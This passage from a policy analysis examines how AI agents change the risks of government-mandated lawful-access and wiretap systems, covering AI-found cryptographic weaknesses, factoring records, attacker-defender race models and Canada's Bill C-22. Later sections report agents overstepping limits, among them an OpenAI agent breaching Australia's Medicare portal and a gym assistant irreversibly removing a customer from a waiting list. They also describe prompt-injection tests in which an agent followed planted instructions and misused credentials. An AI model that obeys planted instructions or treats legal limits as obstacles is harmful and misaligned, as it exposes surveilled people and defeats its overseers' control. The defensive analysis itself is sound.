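The replacement standards have also been attacked, but less seriously. On 30 November, Anthropic released a theoretical attack, also found by unreleased models, on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the post-quantum standards that the government wants everyone to adopt. Independent cryptographers judged it impractical. Anthropic agreed but said it was "somewhat less confident" in the underlying mathematics over the long run. The joint statement treats this attack as unrelated to the weaknesses in the older methods. Switching to the new standards still makes sense, since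 the government is worried about the old methods and not the new ones, but it would be a mistake to build systems that cannot change ciphers again.

### Whether somebody planted the weaknesses

Representative Thomas Massie has predicted that AI will expose secret backdoors in encryption standards. The prediction is reasonable given the history of Dual_EC_DRBG, the random-number generator that the NSA promoted. But neither the companies nor the government has published evidence that anyone planted the weaknesses disclosed in December.

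Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses "have always existed", which suggests that they were not planted. A planted weakness usually depends on a choice that the designer could have made differently, such as the two points in Dual_EC_DRBG or the registers in GEA-1. If the weakness is in the underlying mathematical problem, it affects every product that relies on that problem, whoever wrote the standard.

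An intelligence agency could still have known about a weakness and kept quiet while others adopted the method. Outsiders can't test that idea, or the companies' description, until somebody publishes the mathematics. Massie could also be right about some other standard. An agent could check many other old ciphers with the kind of test that pointed to deliberate weakening in GEA-1.

### The pause in research

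VandeHei reports that the public warnings followed months of private talks, which began in the summer. He also reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this line of work, partly because officials feared that China would steal it. He could not establish whether all the companies had complied.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic's AI cryptography research had been on hold since October, that Google had almost stopped its own in November, and that OpenAI had also paused, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). In October, Birch (2026) remarked in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that cryptography was conspicuously missing from the hundreds of mathematics papers OpenAI had just released. OpenAI's pause may explain the absence, though Birch did not know about it.

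The NSA is considering stricter rules that might require security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, and limit what commercial users can do with AI models for cryptography. The NSA might also get the first look at any significant codebreaking result. Reuters compared the rules with the export controls of the 1990s, but could not determine whether the new rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

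The security expert Christopher Soghoian thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies can do the research that Americans are not allowed to do. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One anonymous source said Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more accommodating and said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

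There is a good case for telling defenders before attackers, and somebody has to decide the order. However, the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. A first look would give it a period in which it knew of a weakness that most of the world did not, a situation its officials have long called "nobody but us". The agency did warn the public in this instance and, by VandeHei's account, did so sooner than the companies had expected. Outsiders would not know if it chose to wait in another case.

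### Old RSA keys

The best published measurements of what agents contribute to codebreaking come from Google DeepMind's work on 1024-bit RSA. NIST no longer allows keys of this length for making new signatures. In September 2026, another research group showed how to forge one such signature without learning the private key. Two DeepMind agents then repeated the experiment on the same key. Antipov (2026) gives the figures in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*. A core-year is one processor core working for a year.

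| | Earlier group | DeepMind's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Computing work | 1,380 core-years | 391 core-years |
| Elapsed time | Five months | Under four days |
| Signing device | Real security hardware | A software imitation, with a test problem known in advance |

The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 experiments across many machines and fixed their own errors. Most of the 3.5-fold saving came from better code and organisation of the computation. The agents did not discover a new way to break RSA.

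Elapsed time fell by a factor of nearly 50, from five months to the 3.2 days that the computation took, but this overstates the agents' contribution. If the earlier group computed throughout, the agents' savings account for a factor of 3.5, and a bigger pool of processors accounts for the remaining factor of about 13. DeepMind had up to 300,000 cores available, which few attackers could match.

An attacker would also need a signing service that would answer about four billion requests. At a thousand requests a second, that would take 46 days, and a careful operator ought to notice. The result therefore shows engineering ability more than a practical threat. Agents did in days, without manual debugging, the sort of programming that usually takes a specialist team months.

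A second DeepMind paper concerns factoring, which recovers the private key itself. By sharing preparatory work among many keys, an attacker could in theory break each additional 1024-bit key for about a thirtieth of the usual cost. The preparation costs roughly as much as breaking one key. If breaking a single key in the ordinary way costs C, then 100 keys would cost

C + 100 × C/30 ≈ 4.3C

instead of 100C. For one key there is no saving at all. The Logjam researchers had found a similar economy in attacks on shared primes, but DeepMind's method exists only on paper. Nobody has implemented it, and the estimate comes from a mathematical model.

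Published methods are still far from breaking longer RSA keys. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure against these attacks. In September, Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis used the company's Claude model to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that this was the second factoring record in 16 days. Claude adapted existing software to run on graphics processors, and the job took ten days and about 30 processor-years (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). That equals roughly 1,100 processors running at once.

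A standard rule of thumb for the best published factoring method puts the work for a number N at about

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Applying it to Weis's result gives a rough idea of the distance to longer keys:

| Key length | Work compared with RSA-896 | Processor-years at the same efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 896 bits | 1 | 30 |
| 1024 bits | About 30 times | About 900 |
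| 2048 bits | About 35 billion times | About 1 trillion |

Better programming of the kind that agents did for DeepMind would not close a gap of 35 billion. Only new mathematics could, so the December disclosures matter much more than the factoring records. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) explains that formal definitions of security already allow for any efficient attacker, including AI, so they still hold. AI makes it less certain that particular problems are hard, a belief that rests on years of failed attempts to solve them. The paper also reports that no laboratory has publicly demonstrated a break of RSA-2048.

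### A weakness that experts had missed

The clearest published case of an AI system finding a new mathematical attack on a cryptographic scheme came in July 2026. The target was HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, which NIST was evaluating as a possible standard. Experts had examined it for two years. According to Birch, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview worked largely on its own for about 60 hours and found a hidden symmetry that roughly halved the scheme's effective key strength.

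For the smallest test version of HAWK, the work of recovering a secret key fell from about 2^64 operations to 2^38. That is a factor of

2^64 ÷ 2^38 = 2^26 ≈ 67 million,

enough to turn an impractical attack into a few hours on one server. Birch gives a cost of around $100,000 in computing time, presumably for finding the attack, since carrying it out on the test version would be cheap. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme. They could have doubled the key size, but Anthropic points out that this would have removed much of what made HAWK attractive.

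People gave Mythos only occasional guidance and non-technical direction. It ran as several cooperating agents in an isolated environment, with access to mathematical software and published research. The agents read the literature, reasoned about the mathematics, ran experiments and then built a complete test to check that the attack worked. The test was important because a false claim to have broken a cipher can take up weeks of experts' time.

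The same model improved an attack on a reduced version of the AES cipher, one with fewer rounds of scrambling. Cryptographers often study such versions to see how much security margin the full cipher has. Neither result compromised a system in use. Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), called the two results "very different in quality", but cautioned that specialists in each area might see them differently.

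Green also thought the timing was fortunate, because the world is still choosing new standards and can drop a weak candidate before anyone depends on it. "This could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis," he wrote (quoted in Willison, 2026), provided that AI does not undermine all the hard problems at once. His argument fits HAWK well, but it fits the December weaknesses less well because they affect methods that people already rely on.

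The HAWK case is also encouraging for anyone who wants agents to examine old or secret ciphers, but it is limited evidence because the agents had a full public description of the scheme and knew to attack it. The outsiders who exposed the weaknesses in GEA-1 and TEA1 first had to obtain the ciphers.

### Flaws in ordinary software

An intruder can often bypass encryption by exploiting a bug in the software around it. AI systems have found bugs in OpenSSL that had gone unnoticed for decades. OpenSSL is among the most closely studied security programs, so programs that few outsiders see probably have similar bugs.

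Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses its Mythos models to find flaws in widely used software so that the makers can fix them. It has found flaws much faster than they have been fixed. In Anthropic's public ledger, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Some of the rest may be minor, and maintainers may have fixed others that are not yet marked as fixed in the ledger, but anyone else whose agent finds a serious unfixed flaw could exploit it.

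### Break-ins outside the laboratory

After finding a flaw, an intruder still has to get into a network, find the valuable system and take something from it. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial models.

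According to the NCSC, the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all the ones it had seen. That should reassure well-run companies, but it is less reassuring for American telephone carriers, whose avoidable weaknesses Salt Typhoon exploited.

An agent can also cause a breach without working for a criminal or a spy. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The agent appears to have exceeded its instructions. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay is almost as troubling as the breach,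 because a government cannot check what an intruder took until it knows about the break-in.

Anthropic reported the best-known deliberate campaign in November 2025. It said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had succeeded against a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved a few important steps. Claude also made things up, including login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Models have improved greatly since then, so the campaign is better evidence of what attackers were already willing to delegate than of what agents can do now.

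No agent in these published accounts broke into a wiretap interface, a store of escrowed keys or any other lawful-access system. The Medicare portal comes closest because it is a government system with sensitive records, but it was not used for surveillance. Agents have shown, against other targets, many of the abilities that breaking into a lawful-access system would require.

No lawful-access system appears in these cases, but that is only weak evidence that agents have never entered one. Anthropic did not name the targeted organisations in its 2025 report. It could see the campaign because the attackers were using its service. A group running an open model on its own computers would leave no record with an AI company, so investigators would have to rely on the victim's logs, and many of the systems that Salt Typhoon breached did not keep proper ones.

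## How AI agents change the risk of a mandated access system

There are no known cases of an AI agent breaking into a lawful-access system, so nobody can estimate the likelihood from past incidents. A simple model can still show which facts matter. One is whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, but whether the law lets defenders remove what the attackers are after can matter even more.

### A race between attackers and defenders

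Suppose a system contains one weakness. Attackers find a way to use it at rate a per year, and defenders find and remove it at rate d. If both rates stay constant, attackers get there first within T years with probability

a/(a + d) × (1 − e^(−(a + d)T)).

The fraction is the attackers' share of the combined speed, which is also their chance of winning a race with no time limit. The expression in brackets is the chance that somebody finishes within T years.

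All the inputs here are invented. Let a be 0.05, so that attackers would need 20 years on average, and let d be 0.20, so that defenders would need five. Over ten years, the attackers' chance is

0.05/0.25 × (1 − e^(−2.5)) = 0.2 × 0.918 ≈ 18%.

If AI makes both sides five times as fast, the chance rises only to 20%. Attackers still account for a fifth of the combined speed, and the small increase comes from races that would otherwise still be unfinished after ten years.

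But defenders are not allowed to remove a function that the law requires, so d = 0 and the formula becomes 1 − e^(−aT). The same fivefold increase then raises the attackers' chance from 39% to 92%.

| Situation | a | d | Attackers' chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removable flaw, no AI | 0.05 | 0.20 | 18% |
| Removable flaw, AI speeds up both sides | 0.25 | 1.00 | 20% |
| Removable flaw, AI speeds up attackers only | 0.25 | 0.20 | 55% |
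| Required function, no AI | 0.05 | 0 | 39% |
| Required function, AI speeds up attackers | 0.25 | 0 | 92% |

The model leaves out how attackers and defenders react to each other and how their speeds change from year to year. It also considers only one flaw, while real systems have more. With ten independent removable flaws, the chance that attackers win at least one race is 87% without AI and 89% with it, so a badly written system can be about as exposed as one with a required function.

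The rate a also means something different in the last two rows, because attackers already know that American carriers have wiretap functions and only have to reach them and make them work. The 92% doesn't measure the harm that a mandate adds, because a spy who fails to reach the wiretap function may still copy calls from ordinary network equipment.

Published models of cyberattacks have a similar structure, although they do not deal with lawful access. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) uses an AI factor of four, where this example uses five. The expected attack surface grew substantially when the factor applied only to attackers. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove that defenders eventually close a finite set of attacks if every remaining attack has a lasting chance of discovery, repairs work,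 and later updates do not undo them. A mandated access function fails the second condition because no permitted repair removes it.

A mandate on encrypted messages also makes users depend on computer security in addition to cryptography, because exceptional access adds a route to the message that relies on passwords, software and staff. In June 2026, Schneier wrote in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* that one extra bit in a cryptographic key doubles the attacker's work and barely affects the defender's, whereas in computer security the advantage can shift between attacker and defender overnight. He also wrote that AI was not advancing cryptography, but the attack on the HAWK signature scheme disproved this a month later. Cryptography is therefore less certain to hold than he suggested, but an access mechanism does nothing to strengthen it.

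### Guards and logs

Engineers can make a required function hard to reach, even though they can't remove it. Suppose that separate networks, login checks and staff procedures stop nine out of ten intruders who would otherwise succeed. Then a falls from 0.05 to 0.005, and the ten-year chance of a successful intrusion falls from 39% to 5%. If AI later makes attackers five times as effective, the chance rises to 22%, still well below the 39% for an unguarded function without AI.

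The guards are mostly software, and defenders may repair them. If an attacker needs a flaw in a guard, defenders can fix it first, and AI may help both sides about equally. This is the best answer to the 92% figure, so the effect of a mandate depends heavily on how well the carrier protects the access system.

But some intruders don't need a software flaw. In April 2026, Schneier predicted in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that attackers would turn to stealing credentials and deceiving people as software improved. A carrier can cancel a stolen password, but it can't permanently remove the risk, because somebody must always hold a valid one.

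Defenders can also keep the access function and evict intruders. If intruders get in at rate a and defenders evict them at rate r, in the long run somebody is inside for a fraction a/(a + r) of the time. With a = 0.25 per year and an average stay of one year, that fraction is 20%. If better logs and AI monitoring cut the average stay to a month, it falls to 2%.

Quick eviction would have helped a great deal in Athens, where the intruders listened for about seven months. It helps much less when the intruder wants a list of surveillance targets or a store of escrowed keys, which may take minutes to copy. A carrier can stop an unauthorised tap, but a foreign intelligence service that has copied the target list still has the names after it is evicted. Replacing stolen escrow keys protects future messages, but not those the thief has already recorded.

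### Secrecy when analysis is cheap

Manufacturers keep most access systems secret, which slows attackers who must work out how the equipment operates. AI makes that work easier. Schneier expects AI systems to become good enough to find flaws in a finished product without its source code. If he is right, secrecy will soon do little to protect equipment that an attacker can buy, such as a police radio.

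Carriers can reasonably reply that an attacker can't easily buy a carrier's administration function, and that it shouldn't be reachable from the open internet. AI reduces the cost of studying a system much more than the cost of obtaining a copy. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the software costs $1 million to obtain and $4 million to analyse. If AI cuts the cost of analysis by 90%, the total falls from $5 million to $1.4 million, a factor of 3.6 instead of ten.

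This reply works best against an outsider who has nothing, and less well against an attacker who is already somewhere in the carrier's network, as Salt Typhoon was at the two companies the FBI described. Carriers also can't seal off a wiretap system completely, because it has to accept orders and deliver the results to the police. Manufacturers sell the same product to many carriers, so one stolen copy could help an attacker against all of them.

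Secrecy also slows down defenders by keeping outside researchers away, and AI could make this cost worse. Suppose that publishing a design gives the rates used above, while secrecy cuts a to 0.025 and d to 0.05:

| Design | Attackers' chance within ten years, no AI | With both sides five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 18% | 20% |
| Secret | 18% | 33% |

Without AI, the secret design does as well as the published one, mainly because there is a 47% chance that neither side finds the flaw in ten years. When both sides work five times as fast, that chance drops to 2%. The outcome then depends on which side is faster, and secrecy has slowed the defenders more than the attackers. Secrecy could still do better with other inputs, for example if it slowed attackers tenfold and the manufacturer paid for thorough private testing.

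Some mandates would make it impossible to keep the access function secret. *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part III* (Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt, 2026) points out that a Canadian lawful-access bill could cover small developers and open-source projects as well as large companies. Anyone can read open-source code, so anyone's agent could study an access function in it. Outside defenders could study the function too, but they could only strengthen its protections, not remove it.

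### More attackers, or the same ones working faster

In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) warned that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors", according to The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026). CEPA's *What's the Best Way to Defend Against AI Hacking?* predicts that the ability to find flaws will spread widely from a few laboratories, as earlier offensive techniques did. Schneier expects AI companies' monitoring to matter less and less as people run powerful models on their own computers.

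AI agents may add little to the danger from spies if they only give less skilled groups abilities that states have had for years. Chinese hackers reached American wiretap systems without any known help from an AI agent, and intelligence services have the strongest motive to try again.

AI could add a lot to the total risk even if it helps only attackers other than states. Suppose states account for 0.04 of the attackers' combined annual rate of 0.05, and everybody else for 0.01. If AI doesn't change the states' rate but makes everybody else ten times as effective, the combined rate rises to 0.14. The ten-year chance that somebody gets into a required function then rises from 39% to 75%.

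Those extra intruders would probably want different things. A criminal gang might care little about diplomats but want to know whether the police were listening to its phones. Criminals already forge emergency requests to get customer data, so some clearly see value in the authorities' channels. Others may find ordinary fraud easier and never try to break into a wiretap system, even if they could.

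Agents could also help states, whose skilled staff can work on only so many networks at once. Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, adds that a failed attempt does an attacker very little harm. A thousand automated attempts are still a success if only three of them work. A spy service that fears discovery would be more careful, but Ellis says that the people running Chinese operations have worried less about being caught since around 2019 or 2020.

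The evidence for any particular multiplier is poor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI is contributing to faster and larger attacks, but that its exact effect on their frequency is unknown. Some of the recorded increase in attacks could come from better detection. The factor of five in the examples is therefore only a way to compare systems. The comparison between removable and required functions is more reliable than any of the percentages.

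### Repair and the speed of carriers

The race stays nearly even only if defenders speed up as much as attackers. Defenders have some advantages, since they can examine their own source code and share what they find with other companies. Each flaw they repair is also gone for good, so attackers have to keep finding new ones.

Carriers have a reputation for slow repairs, which Ellis, a security entrepreneur, blames on change-control rules, procurement and old, forgotten equipment. Engineers have to test updates first because a bad one can cut off customers. Ellis also writes that Salt Typhoon's victims describe their networks as fully infested and have no concrete plan to evict the hackers completely. His opinion piece gives no figures on repair times, but it fits the FCC's finding that the hackers used publicly known flaws.

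AI may speed up finding a flaw far more than removing it. Suppose a carrier spends one of its five years finding the flaw and the other four testing a repair and installing it everywhere. AI that searches five times as fast cuts the total only to 4.2 years. If attackers also become five times as fast, their chance of succeeding within ten years rises from about a fifth to about half. It would return to about a fifth only if repairs became five times as fast too.

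*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that the expected number of successful exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both the discovery and the patching of flaws. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models how a growing backlog makes staff worse at choosing what to fix first, while the unrepaired flaws help an intruder spread from one system to the next. Faster discovery alone is therefore a poor defence. Having fewer exposed systems and weaker connections between them also helps, but a wiretap mandate requires a system with connections across the carrier's network.

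Slow repair is not inevitable. T-Mobile caught the hackers early, and carriers promised the FCC that they would install updates faster. Cost may be a harder obstacle to overcome. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the defender spends only what is worthwhile, and under some conditions its best choice is to pay for neither discovery nor repair. A carrier pays the full cost of protecting its wiretap system, while the government and callers suffer much of the damage from a theft. The carrier may therefore spend too little even if it calculates its own interests correctly.

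### What a proof of correct code would cover

Formal verification offers more protection than faster repair. Engineers write a precise specification of what a program must do, then prove mathematically that the code meets it, and a computer checks every step of the proof. For a wiretap system, the specification might state that no tap can start without a matching order on file, or continue after the order expires. A valid proof would rule out every coding error that could break those rules, including errors nobody had thought of. AI agents could make such proofs practical for large programs, where they used to take too much labour.

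Verification would change the numbers considerably. If a guard has no coding errors, attackers have none to find, so their rate would fall instead of merely being matched by defenders. Verification is probably the most valuable thing AI could offer defenders for the parts of an access system that decide who may start a tap.

A proof shows only that code matches its specification, and several of the best-known failures were in the design. They include Clipper's short checksum, the low capacity for call records in the American wiretap standard, and the flaw in TLS behind Logjam. These weaknesses would have remained even if engineers had proved that their code matched the designs. Writing the specification carefully might have exposed some of them, but only if somebody had thought to check for that kind of problem.

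A proof covers only the code that the engineers checked. The Athens intruders changed a switch's software after Vodafone had installed it, so a carrier would also need a trustworthy way to confirm that the verified version was still running.

Verified code does not stop the misuse of valid credentials either. If the specification says that an authorised employee may start a tap, the program must obey anyone who logs in as that employee. It would also have to accept a properly formatted order from a hijacked police account. Requiring two employees to approve each tap would make misuse harder. Engineers could prove that the software enforced this rule, but not that both employees were honest or had read the order.

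### Agents that process orders

An agent used inside the access system raises different problems, because an attacker may only need to influence the agent. A carrier could use an agent to read each court order, extract the phone number and dates, and prepare the entry that starts a tap. A police agency could use one to pick out the relevant intercepted messages.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) is general advice on AI agents from six national cyber agencies in the Five Eyes countries, including the NSA and CISA. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The guidance doesn't discuss wiretaps, but the agencies tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. It is hard to see how processing wiretap orders could meet that test. The advice isn't binding, though, and the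 agencies expect to revise it as security practices mature.

Their main worry is privilege, meaning what an agent's account allows it to do. In one of their examples, an agent that handles purchasing has wide access to a company's financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool the agent uses gains all of the agent's powers. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted account performed every action.

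The equivalent in a wiretap system would be worse than a false payment. If an attacker took over the program that an agent used to read scanned orders, the agent might enter a tap on someone no court had named. Comparing the carrier's master list with the running taps would not reveal the false tap, because it would be on the list with what looked like an order attached. To find it, somebody would have to compare the entry with the court's own records.

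The guidance calls one version of this problem a "confused deputy", in which a person with few privileges gets a more powerful agent to act for them. Even without a break-in, an agent that could see every agency's taps on a phone might answer a local officer's innocent question with information from an intelligence service's tap. The usual remedy is to give the agent only the permissions of the person it is serving at that moment.

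Agents also tend to accumulate permissions. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes agents whose combined access rights nobody approved as a whole, because different managers granted them separately. Companies normally have managers periodically confirm what their employees can access, but these reviews may miss agents. An agent's account can also stay active after its project ends, which gives an intruder an unmonitored way in.

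### Instructions hidden in the evidence

An AI model reads both its instructions and its data as text, and it can mistake one for the other. In a prompt injection attack, somebody plants instructions in a document or message, hoping an agent will follow them. Most organisations can reduce the danger by limiting what their agents read. A police agency can't do this with intercepted messages, because its suspects write them.

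Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, tested how easily such problems arise. He gave an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools, including ones that could run commands and contact websites, and ran each of four scenarios ten times. In one scenario, the agent followed instructions planted in a file in nine of the ten runs. In another, it used a more powerful tool than the task required in four runs. The other two tested whether it would expose or misuse credentials in its environment, and it behaved unsafely in every run. Simple defences, such as filtering the text and removing credentials, reduced these failures substantially.

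This was a small test of an older model on programming tasks, in scenarios designed to provoke mistakes. A result of nine out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, and newer models may resist better. But even a much lower rate would be a problem if a suspect can send unlimited messages. If an agent followed one planted instruction in a thousand, and the attempts were independent, a suspect who made a thousand attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

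The effect of a successful attack would depend on what the agent could do. An agent that could only mark messages as relevant or irrelevant might hide evidence from the police, just as a suspect could make a wiretap lose call records in the work of Sherr and colleagues. An agent that could also search other case files and send email might disclose an investigation. Keeping those abilities separate is a more reliable defence than depending on the model to recognise every trick.

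### Human approval and the audit trail

The guidance recommends that a person approve any action with serious consequences, and that the system's designers decide which actions those are. CALEA already requires a person to approve the start of a wiretap. Goel rates human approval as the most secure option for sensitive operations but warns of approval fatigue, where people stop looking closely at what they approve.

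*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026) reports the conclusions of thirty experts who met in Valencia in March. They say that effective oversight requires somebody who understands the situation and has the power, the authority and a procedure to intervene. A supervisor may see only the agent's final output when the mistake happened several steps earlier, and another company may control the relevant logs. An employee who approves a tap should therefore read the court order and not just the agent's summary. This takes time and so reduces the savings from using the agent.

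Detailed logs help investigators find out what went wrong, but the experts also describe a conflict between accountability and privacy. A log of everything a wiretap agent read and did would name the people under surveillance and might include their messages. It would be a second copy of information that foreign spies have sought from carriers. The carrier could encrypt the log and limit who reads it, but would still have one more valuable set of data to protect.

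Courts may need those records too. The guidance notes that an agent can respond differently to two identical requests. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), a paper on AI for police responses to cyberattacks, says that reproducing an AI system's reasoning in court remains difficult. A defence lawyer could reasonably ask why the agent discarded some of a client's messages, and the police might not have a good answer.

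An agent could still be useful without the power to start a tap or release data. It might read incoming orders and warn an employee about a wrong legal citation or an unusual sender. A planted instruction could then make it miss a forgery, but the forgery would still have to fool an employee. Ordinary software can copy a phone number from a standard form, and the six agencies advise organisations to consider simpler solutions before adopting an agent.

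### Agents that exceed their instructions

There is little evidence that an agent might misuse a lawful-access system just to finish a task, with no attacker involved. Agents have exceeded their instructions elsewhere, including in the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, but most public cases are minor or happened in tests.

Schneier (2026) describes two days that the programmer Simon Willison spent with Anthropic's Fable model. Willison asked it to find the cause of a stray scroll bar in a web application. The agent opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool and set up a local web server to collect measurements, none of which Willison had requested. It found the bug, and Schneier reports no harm. He also gives a hypothetical example of an agent breaking into an airline's database to book a seat on a full flight.

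In August 2026, an AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, according to an ABC News report summarised by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). The assistant could not undo the removal. The user had wanted a place in a class but had not explicitly approved this way of getting one. A gym's waiting list is very different from a wiretap system, and the agency relied on a news report for the facts.

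An outside agent with an ordinary task would rarely have a reason to seek out a carrier's wiretap equipment. The risk is easier to imagine for an agent that already has some access. A detective might give an agent an account on a carrier's portal for police requests and tell it to locate a suspect. If the court order covered only call records, the agent might request location data anyway, or describe the case as an emergency to get a faster answer. No known case resembles this, but the agent would only need to treat a legal limit as an obstacle to get around, as the gym assistant apparently did with the booking rules.

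The race model is of little use for these incidents because no attacker is searching for a weakness. The number of incidents would depend on how many agents had relevant access, how many tasks they performed and how often they overstepped. The public cases provide none of these figures, and they are a biased sample because the news covers agents caught breaking rules but not the millions of uneventful tasks.

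The defences are better understood than the risk. A portal can refuse any request that goes beyond the court order on file. That would stop an overzealous agent as well as a dishonest officer, provided the agent could not change the order or declare an emergency by itself.

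## Current access laws, and whether AI will raise demand for more

Some governments that require companies to build access mechanisms also promise not to require dangerous ones. The latest example is Canada's Lawful Access Act, Bill C-22, which the government introduced in March 2026 and the Senate passed, with amendments, on 3 December. The bill lets a company refuse to create a "systemic vulnerability". How well this protects against future AI agents depends on whether the term covers a mechanism that resists today's attackers but would not resist the agents of a few years from now.

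### What Bill C-22 requires

Part 2 of the bill deals with access mechanisms. It applies to "electronic service providers", which the law professor Michael Geist, in *Could Bill C-22 Make Canadians Less Safe?*, takes to mean just about anyone who offers a digital service. The government would designate some of them as "core providers" and could require these companies to:

- develop, test and maintain the means to extract and organise information that the authorities have permission to see;
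- install and maintain devices through which the authorities can get it;
- keep metadata for a set period.

The minister of public safety could impose the same duties on any other provider by secret order. The provider would have a chance to object, and the Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge who reviews some activities of Canada's intelligence agencies, would have to approve the order.

CALEA lists four capabilities and applies mainly to telephone and broadband companies, while Bill C-22 leaves the details to later regulations and orders. *(Un)forced Errors* (Khoo, Robertson and Israel, 2026), a submission from the Citizen Lab research group and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, concludes that the government could impose any obligation on any provider, including a duty to embed surveillance tools in a service. It asks Parliament to withdraw Part 2 of the bill.

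The metadata rule is broad too. The original bill let the government require providers to keep metadata for up to a year, but the House of Commons lowered the limit to six months, according to The Dispute Index's *Canada Bill C-22* (2026). Khoo and her colleagues objected that the bill did not define metadata, which could include a person's contacts, movements and apps. Officials also want records that providers don't keep today, such as signals between phones and cell towers. They told a Senate committee that limiting the rule to data that providers already collect "would undermine one of the key goals of the legislation", according to Geist's *Doubling Down on Metadata* (2026).

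Salt Typhoon stole call records that American carriers kept for their own billing, so CALEA added little to that part of the loss. A Canadian retention duty could create records that would not otherwise exist. The six-month limit reduces the danger, but it helps less the longer an intruder stays. Compared with a twelve-month limit, an intruder who copies everything in one day gets six months of records instead of twelve, while one who stays for a year gets 18 months instead of 24.

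### The "systemic vulnerability" test

The original bill defined a systemic vulnerability as a weakness in a service's "electronic protections", such as encryption or login checks, that creates "a substantial risk" of someone accessing secure information they have no right to. A provider does not have to comply with a requirement that would force it to introduce such a weakness or prevent it from fixing one.

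In the version that reached the Senate, a risk counted only if it rested on recognised international technical standards. The Senate committee voted eight to five to remove that condition, which is an improvement because standards usually lag behind attacks. ETSI's standard for police radios included a cipher with an effective 32-bit key for about 25 years. Under the old wording, an official could have dismissed a warning about AI agents until a standards body had accepted it.

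The amended test still doesn't specify which attackers to consider or how far ahead to look. A well-guarded wiretap function might have a 5% chance of a successful intrusion over ten years. If AI makes attackers five times as effective, the chance rises to more than 20%. A minister who considers a 10% risk substantial would approve the function today, but it would fail the same test a few years later.

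The company might then argue that it could repair the weakness only by removing the function. If the courts or the minister accepted this, the safeguard would apply for as long as the function existed. A mandate needs a lasting safeguard like this if attackers keep improving. But another section of the original bill says a provider under a ministerial order "must comply with it", and Geist found no clear way to resolve the contradiction.

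The test also looks at one service at a time. Suppose the government gives orders to 50 companies, and each company's access system has only a 2% chance of a break-in over ten years. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%,

yet perhaps none of the 50 companies would have grounds to refuse.

Even after the Senate's changes, the definition excludes risks that relate only to people subject to a warrant. Read literally, it would not cover a mechanism that exposed only the names and calls of people under surveillance. This could be a serious gap, because some of the most sensitive information Salt Typhoon took concerned court-ordered surveillance.

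It is also doubtful that the right people would apply the test. The minister who orders the access would decide whether it is safe, and the commissioner who reviews the order is a judge, not an engineer. Secrecy would make it hard for a company to consult outside researchers, who found the flaws in Clipper, CLEAR and the TETRA ciphers. Geist wants an independent technical assessment before the government imposes any capability, and wants companies to have the right to go to court.

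### The argument in Parliament

Canada's House of Commons completed the committee review, report stage and final vote on the lawful access bill in a single day, 18 June 2026. The committee had 30 minutes to review the clauses, according to Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee* (2026). Opposition parties wanted to address privacy concerns, but the Liberal government shut down debate, according to Global News' *Liberals dismiss ‘tinfoil hat’ privacy fears as lawful access bill passes*.

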